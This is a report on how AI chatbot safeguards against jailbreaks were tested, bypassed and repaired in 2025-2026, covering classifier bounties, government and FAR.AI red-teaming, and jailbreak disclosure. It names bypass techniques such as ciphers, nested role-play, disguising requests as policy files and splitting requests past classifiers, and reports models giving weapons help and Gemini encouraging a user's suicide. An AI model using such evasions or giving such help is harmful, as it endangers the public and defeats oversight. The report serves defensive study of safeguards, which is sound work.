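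None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers required only half the detail an unguarded model gave. When they required the full detail, no report covered more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six. A few missing answers can ruin a long project. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar calculation, but warn that it assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult.

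One report seemed to succeed because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. In many of the other high-scoring reports, participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. The bounty results are therefore weak evidence of how well a filter that a company could use would work.

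Anthropic then trained a version that needed less computing power and had a longer list of allowed topics. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time on Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so chemists and students were affected more.

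From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to break this kind of system on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

The winning methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. People had been using role-play since 2022 and encodings since 2023. The classifiers had made these kinds of attack much more laborious but had not eliminated them.

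The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But participants had only that week, and a determined attacker would have longer.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original pair of classifiers. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They could get past the output classifier, which checked only the answer, by having the model disguise that answer with metaphors or substitute words. For example, if a user and a chatbot agree to call the butler "the umbrella", someone who reads only "the umbrella did it" can't tell that the butler is guilty.

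Two attacks that combined such tricks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the wide difference between the two suggested that attackers could find tricks that reduced accuracy less.

The researchers responded with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each part of a chatbot's answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers attacked three systems, and the researchers counted a jailbreak as a serious success if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

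| System | Attack queries | Serious successes | Successes per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

At the original rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four successes, so finding only two could easily be luck. The two newer systems together had seven successes, compared with about 15 expected at the original rate, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and payments for the last test.

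The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the original pair. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check. This version cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from using a newer model for the larger classifier.

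The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which reuses the activations the chatbot has already computed:

p(harmful) = σ(w · activations + b).

Training sets w and b, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training averages the scores over several tokens to keep one odd token from causing a false alarm. With scores of −3, −3, 4 and −3, the third token alone would give a probability of 98%, but the average of −1.25 gives 22%.

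This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Anthropic reports a fortyfold reduction in compute, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than the original pair of classifiers. Relative to the original pair, the reduction is about 27-fold. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

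Although everyone who wrote the paper worked at Anthropic, it reports that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. No one in the program found a jailbreak that extracted fully detailed answers to every question. A bounty program tests a system only against its own participants, who may not include the best attackers.

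### Blocking a family after seeing one example

If somebody will eventually get past any classifier, the developer also needs to repair it quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a single example. This approach could be useful after an outside report. Anthropic later retrained a classifier after a report from Amazon.

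The developer first detects a successful jailbreak. A language model then summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. In the main experiment, it wrote 1,000 prompts for each kind of attack. The developer then trains an input filter on these prompts and on ordinary messages, and sets the threshold so that the filter should refuse no more honest users than before.

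The researchers tried this on GPT-4o and two small open models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They used six kinds of attack, including PAIR, encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. After one example of each kind, further attacks of the same kinds succeeded over 240 times less often. Variants absent from the training examples, such as Morse code when the examples had used other codes, succeeded over 15 times less often.

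A cheaper method had a language model write text patterns to match the known attacks. It also reduced familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but did noticeably worse than the trained filter on new variants. The experiment measured the difference between something like a prompt block and something closer to a class-level defense.

The method probably works less well than the results suggest. Peng and colleagues chose the new variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting an attack until it got past the updated filter. They also measured false alarms on the same public collection of messages that supplied the harmless training examples. They acknowledge that this may partly explain why refusals barely increased.

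The study also assumes that a developer can recognize the first harmful answers after users have received them. That may be good enough against an attacker who needs weeks of help, because the developer can block the jailbreak partway through, but it doesn't help if the first answer was all the attacker needed.

### Government testers and rising effort

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much of this testing before attackers have a chance to. Its team attacks a developer's safeguards, reports what worked, waits for changes and attacks again. Anthropic thanks the institute and the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan for testing other prototypes of its classifiers.

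Davies said in December 2025 that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about five hours to break others, depending on the company. He expected attacks to grow more complicated wherever skilled people kept trying, because his team had found a better method each time the defenses improved.

UK AISI later automated attacks on classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says the project took months of research, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. By comparison, a successor to the DAN prompt took one person an evening to write. The increase in effort is progress for the defenders, although an attack can be easy to repeat once someone has developed it.

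UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would solve the problem, and recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, but a normal account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. An attacker could try to spread the work over many accounts, so monitoring would ideally link them. Both companies learned of the findings before publication and developed specific countermeasures, which the institute is still helping them test.

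The institute also tested OpenAI's models before release. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of attack and repair. The testers could see the wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its monitoring model and each classifier's decisions in real time. They found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the model seemed to retain its full ability.

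OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch. This is among the strongest evidence that outside findings changed a product, because OpenAI itself describes both the reports and the fixes. But the institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks in a cybersecurity test under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. Developers therefore can't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, although the Gaelic attack and the tricks used on Claude Opus 4 had done so. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10% of the tasks under this jailbreak. After OpenAI's changes it solved none, though that result applies only to this one attack.

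### The AI Security Leaderboard

Most of these results come from developers or testers working with them, and each group used its own questions and rules. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which opened in July 2026, applies the same attacks to flagship models from four companies.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are basic strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill gaps in an invented technical manual. The others add things like a persona, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a follow-up message. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

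A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500. The researchers tried each on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests for that area. To meet FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak, it had to succeed on 75% of those 72.

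| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These counts include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one area. Startlingly, 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, even though the expert had chosen techniques that tend to work in general and hadn't tailored them to Grok.

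The averages in the table divide the total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. They can mislead, because ten small variations on one idea count as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker who pays 10 cents per attempt, tries 50 combinations and makes an average of 20 attempts with each would spend $100. The real calculation also corrects for near-duplicates. By this method, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the area. The testers found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model, so even the weakest safeguards in the test were evidently much better in that area.

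FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the Grok results less precisely than the full report does. It says $58 bought an attack that extracted harmful information in every area tested, and that $24 was enough for cyber alone. The full report counts a jailbreak that works in only one area, lists none for biology on Grok, and puts the careful attacker's cost for cyber at $206. All of these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they're better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

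The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical limit, not a price anyone paid. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The testers can be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 combinations work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could still work. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely but don't rule it out.

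FAR.AI used the results to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to stop known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in the five areas. Developers have little excuse for failing it, because other companies already use the defenses it relies on, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors of a model's reasoning and activations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that passing proves much less than failing does, because the test deliberately left out some attacks.

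### Where the known attacks still work

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found one in every round of testing on the same family of models. Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI sent fixed scripts through the public API in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks reported before the model's launch on July 9. UK AISI attacked earlier versions of the safeguards, could adjust each attempt based on the result of the last, and had inside information that no ordinary attacker would get. It also tested long tasks, while FAR.AI tested only chat.

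FAR.AI's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had developed one in only six hours. A zero on the leaderboard evidently means that an attacker can't rely on familiar techniques and a fixed script, though a skilled team may still succeed.

In the areas FAR.AI tested, then, the known families of jailbreak mostly no longer work as ready-made attacks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. They probably remain useful as parts of other attacks, as role-play and ciphers were in Anthropic's 2025 challenge. FAR.AI's results don't cover optimized suffixes, because it excluded GCG and every other method that searches for an attack by testing it repeatedly against the target.

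Google and SpaceXAI have not blocked these families of attacks, except perhaps for biology. In July 2026, both companies sold flagship models that anyone with FAR.AI's tools could break for a few hundred dollars, using techniques that mostly came from public sources. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication. They say the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated work, with Anthropic deploying its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defenses that July. The methods behind these safeguards are public, so Google and SpaceXAI could copy them, but probably not in a few weeks.

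Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, the strongest protection covers only a few subjects. Davies says this is why a model can look very secure in its system card while people on social media quickly post toxic text it produced. A filter trained on rules about chemical weapons is not trained to block a request for a phishing email or a violent picture.

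## What happened to jailbreaks that outsiders reported, 2025 to 2026

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several chatbots has several companies to tell. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of ordinary software flaws to the affected companies, helped arrange time for repairs, and then published a notice. In spring 2025, it tried the same process with two jailbreaks.

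### Two jailbreaks and one published reply

Two outsiders reported the jailbreaks described in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In the first, called Inception, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the chatbot acts as if it had no safeguards. In the second, the user asks how the chatbot should *not* answer a request, then alternates between prohibited questions and ordinary ones.

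The center lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. It lists all but Meta AI as vulnerable to the second jailbreak. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, and the center took this as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rated the jailbreaks themselves low in severity.

It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, which it named as the company behind Grok, on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The note has no entry for Microsoft.

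The note includes a statement from DeepSeek, dated March 27, and records that the center had received none from the other six companies. DeepSeek said the model had made up the "internal parameters" and system prompt it seemed to reveal. It therefore considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. The center marked DeepSeek "not affected" by Inception, although the same note lists it among the vulnerable services.

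The CERT Coordination Center wrote in a note that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note's individual entries don't support this, since the only published statement describes no specific change. Companies may have told the center more in private, but the note doesn't show which of them changed anything or whether a reworded version of the jailbreak would still work.

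In the same month, the security company HiddenLayer published a template that disguises a harmful request as a policy or configuration file. HiddenLayer reported that this one template worked on all the major models of the time.

Developers don't always block attacks that are already public. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported in May 2025 that a jailbreak still worked on many of the models they tested, more than seven months after its main idea had appeared online. They told the major developers and found many of the responses inadequate. Developers could have found this attack online, so a lack of private warnings can't explain why it still worked.

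### A research prompt that became a jailbreak

One later case is much better documented. In August 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, at the AI safety research program MATS, was working on monitors to detect an AI agent secretly working against its users. To get examples for the monitors to learn from, Barton-Cooper had one model invent records of agents misbehaving and a second model judge how realistic they were.

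On September 9, Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt that produced these records. Two or three hours of changes turned it into a template that would get a model to answer almost any harmful question inserted into it. After about three days of testing, the template worked on three of four leading models without model-specific changes.

Barton-Cooper later found that other people had already published every technique in the template. The template combines a claim of authority, a fictional purpose, a role for the model to play, and a rigid format like the one HiddenLayer had used. Removing the most important part lowered the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47% of the questions. A patch aimed at one part might therefore work much better for one company than for another.

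Barton-Cooper began reporting the template in September 2025, has kept it private, and eventually tested it on 23 models from seven companies. The test used 179 harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success. Most models were tested twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. The table shows success rates for selected models.

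| Company | Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | Not tested | 11.2% |
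| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | Not supported |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |

None of the 23 models is from OpenAI, so the test can't show how ChatGPT would have responded. The test ran one template once and used an automated judge to score the answers. Barton-Cooper estimates that roughly 1% of the answers scored as successes were scored wrongly. A biologist at SecureBio read some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok and found some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically flawed, but judged that the answers still gave extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics.

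The template can also be used against users. In one variant, Barton-Cooper wrapped it around innocent messages to make the model secretly harm the person writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to an invented user who had just lost a job by encouraging suicide. The operator of a malicious app could add the template to real users' messages without their seeing it.

### Who fixed it, and who may not have

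Newer models resisted the template better at every company with more than one model in the test, except DeepSeek. But an improvement after September 2025 doesn't prove that the report caused it.

Anthropic's newer models did best against the template, but the company had deployed its classifiers in May 2025, months before the template existed. About half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 got empty replies, which suggests that a separate filter had stopped them. Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and still never gave a fully harmful answer, so its training probably accounted for much of its resistance. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the questions when Barton-Cooper asked them directly, usually explaining that the information was already public, so the template may even have made the model more cautious.

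Meta's result also suggests a defense that covers more than one prompt. With reasoning on, Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for any of the 179 questions, with or without the template, which suggests that Meta's safeguards responded to the subject matter. With reasoning off, the safeguards blocked only 64% of the requests that used the template, and the model itself refused most of the others. The attack's one apparent success was probably a grading error.

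The evidence on SpaceXAI is harder to interpret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that Barton-Cooper emailed the company's designated safety address in October 2025. The email included screenshots of very harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automatic reply. Mindgard got the same response in 2026.

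Grok 4 was one of the easiest models to break with the template between September and November 2025, but in the later test it gave fully harmful answers to only 11.2% of the questions. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened the model after releasing it. By then, a biology risk flag often appeared in Grok's visible reasoning just before the model refused a biology question. SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed that it acted on the report.

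Whatever SpaceXAI changed, the protection was narrow. Grok 4.5 resisted almost every request made through this template, but in FAR.AI's tests it was the easiest of four flagship models to break with other combinations of known techniques. An outsider who retested only the reported jailbreak would have wrongly concluded that the company had solved the problem.

Barton-Cooper says that some developers fixed the vulnerability and others kept releasing flagship models without addressing it, but doesn't say which developers are in each group. Judging by the results, Google and DeepSeek are the most likely to be in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave fully harmful answers to 26 of the 29 cyberattack questions when it used little reasoning. Google's models improved steadily from one generation to the next, which looks more like the result of general safety training than of a quick fix in response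 to one report.

It is also unclear when each company learned of the template. Barton-Cooper tried to contact all of the affected developers but could share it only with those that were reachable. DeepSeek may never have received it, in which case its poor results are weak evidence of how it handles reports.

### Where outsiders can send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper had difficulty reaching developers partly because of their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must be accepted into a program and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher can't see.

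OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing a jailbreak outside the program without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. If a jailbreak works on both companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the other. Anthropic has since opened a separate program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that requires no such agreement.

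Some secrecy is reasonable, because if a researcher publishes a jailbreak for weapons questions before the developer has fixed it, other people can use it straight away. That danger is much smaller after the fix, so it doesn't justify indefinite silence. Coordinated disclosure in computer security traditionally limited secrecy to a few months, during which the researcher could still warn other affected companies in private.

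Nondisclosure agreements with no end date also make it harder to tell whether a fix covers more than the reported prompt. Other outsiders can't test variants of a jailbreak they don't know about, and the researcher who reported it, who is best able to test them, has agreed not to discuss the results.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws, which cover problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI does direct reports about its models to the email address that Barton-Cooper used.

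Google says it prefers that users report jailbreaks through the buttons inside its products because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng, Michael and colleagues support this, at least for attackers who don't adapt to the new filter.

Google is probably right that a lasting repair takes time, and the gradual improvement of its models fits that view. But this is a poor reason to refuse detailed reports, because even a slow repair can't start until someone learns about the weakness. In the meantime, Google can block the known attack, and it can use the example in later training.

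The buttons are a weak substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark one answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but can't describe the method that produced it. A report of a universal jailbreak would therefore look like a complaint about a single bad answer. Users who mark an answer as unsafe get no acknowledgment, and Google warns that completing the legal form for unlawful answers doesn't guarantee any action.

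Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others. But he and Barton-Cooper say that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't promise to act. They suspect that companies also have a financial reason to avoid written records, because an acknowledged report could help someone sue them for negligence. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. No public evidence shows that fear of lawsuits caused any of the unanswered emails, and an understaffed safety team would explain them equally well.

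### Safe harbor and shared reports

Researchers may also lose their accounts for looking for jailbreaks, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a *safe harbor*, a public commitment not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. This would let more people look for weaknesses and report them openly, though it wouldn't oblige developers to fix them.

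In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for describing flaws in AI systems, broader disclosure programs at the developers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. With such a system, Barton-Cooper could have filed one report instead of searching for a contact at each company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and let researchers publish after a deadline. It would also publish how long each company took to fix the reported problems. For now, they ask developers to limit nondisclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix.

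In July 2026, researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, this open-source software sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process. People who find flaws no longer have to work out where to send their reports, but developers can still choose not to respond. When the center reported two jailbreaks in 2025, it published a statement from one of the seven companies it listed.

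Developers also share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to say publicly how much they use the agreement, since a report to one member could in principle protect the others' users.

### The US government's covert tests

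The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested chatbots without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its report is dated October 16, 2026, and came out on November 18.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They used two of the chatbots to try to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to try to plan an attack on the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours of testing each, all four provided information that could help someone carry out such an attack, including a method and a location.

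Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists these as role-play, encoded requests, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and conversations that escalate in small steps, and lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series. The Gemini result is not very surprising, because Barton-Cooper's template got fully harmful answers to 71.5% of questions from Gemini 3 Flash at minimal reasoning. But the tests are good evidence that ordinary customers could still use published methods, because old techniques worked on current products.

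The GAO hid which chatbot produced which plan and withheld its prompts so that nobody could copy them. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular company has fixed its product.

The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called them largely viable, though they couldn't safely test every instruction. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions some mistakes, including misplaced roads on a map and high walls that would have hidden the targets. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators put the plans together using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers, which makes Hassan's audit look less like a test of the chatbots alone.

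The tests can't be used to rank the four chatbots, because each faced only one scenario and the scenarios differed. They also can't show how much the chatbots helped. The GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new but said the chatbots had combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim is plausible but untested, because the GAO had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. When Anthropic raised this point, the GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

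Safeguards that took effect after a chatbot had answered offered little protection. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but a real attacker could have saved a copy by then. The auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were a safety measure or a software error.

### How the companies answered the GAO

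Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system through misrepresentation, and it described protections it had added since the tests. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. Anthropic apparently did not yet have everything it needed to find the exact weakness. Developers often complain that outside reports are too vague, and here the GAO's caution may have slowed a fix.

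Google said the tests had used earlier models and that it was still improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including safety training, moderation and the model's ability to refuse requests with hidden harmful intent. Neither company connected a specific change to the GAO's findings in these replies. SpaceXAI's claim fits the better results that Barton-Cooper got from newer Grok models, but FAR.AI's July tests showed that substantial weaknesses remained.

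OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. MeriTalk reports that the GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. Both positions can be true, since ChatGPT may have helped with a plan that depended heavily on the investigators. The published summary doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed. The GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so at least one developer received enough to study the conversations closely.

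OpenAI also gave the most specific evidence of improvement. It reran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. According to IBTimes UK, the report included no independent verification of this claim.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a replay is an easy test to pass, because live investigators would have responded to each refusal by trying something else. "Generally" also allows for some harmful answers, and an attacker may need only a few. The replay shows that the old conversations would probably work less well for an attacker today. To find out whether a new conversation could still succeed, the GAO would have to give its investigators another 12 hours with Astra.

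## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales that followed, June to November 2026

Five months before the GAO published its findings, the US government reacted far more strongly to a single jailbreak. On June 12, 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, which made Fable 5 look for flaws in software. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws.

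### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got around all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a powerful tool for breaking into computers.

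The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was an export control, a restriction on giving sensitive technology to foreigners, and it applied both abroad and inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers.

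On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### What the bypass did

Anthropic said on June 12 that the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fixing a flaw requires finding it first, which is also where an attacker starts. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws this way, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

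The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, and by June 12 officials had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic. The company believed officials were worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That worry is understandable, because a bypass found within three days of launch could mean that worse ones would follow.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Before the launch, testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new flagship model. The security researcher Katie Moussouris also regarded what Fable 5 had done as ordinary defensive work.

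Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. It also says every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

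But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Amazon's technique might also have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that the other models would miss. A few easy examples aren't enough to confirm Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the report is unpublished. They don't know which software the researchers used, what they typed or how often it worked. Anthropic also hasn't said whether it told the weaker models where to look, and checking one suspicious file is much easier than searching a whole program.

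Anthropic's descriptions changed too. Its June 12 statement mentions only a few minor, known flaws, while its June 30 post also mentions the exploit code. The later post still describes everything Fable 5 did as routine defensive work. That description fits the search for flaws better than the exploit, since Anthropic lists writing exploits among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should refuse. Defenders do write exploits, though, to confirm that a flaw is real.

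### The safety margin

Anthropic considered the bypass minor partly because it had set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic calls these extra refusals the *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a chatbot must keep a novel's murderer secret. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to give the secret away, and blocks anything above a threshold. A user then finds a disguise that lowers every score by 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

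| Request | Score | Score in disguise | Disguised, threshold 0.5 | Disguised, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The murderer's name | 0.9 | 0.6 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The clues in the last chapter | 0.7 | 0.4 | Answered | Blocked |
| The plot of the first chapter | 0.3 | 0.0 | Answered | Answered |

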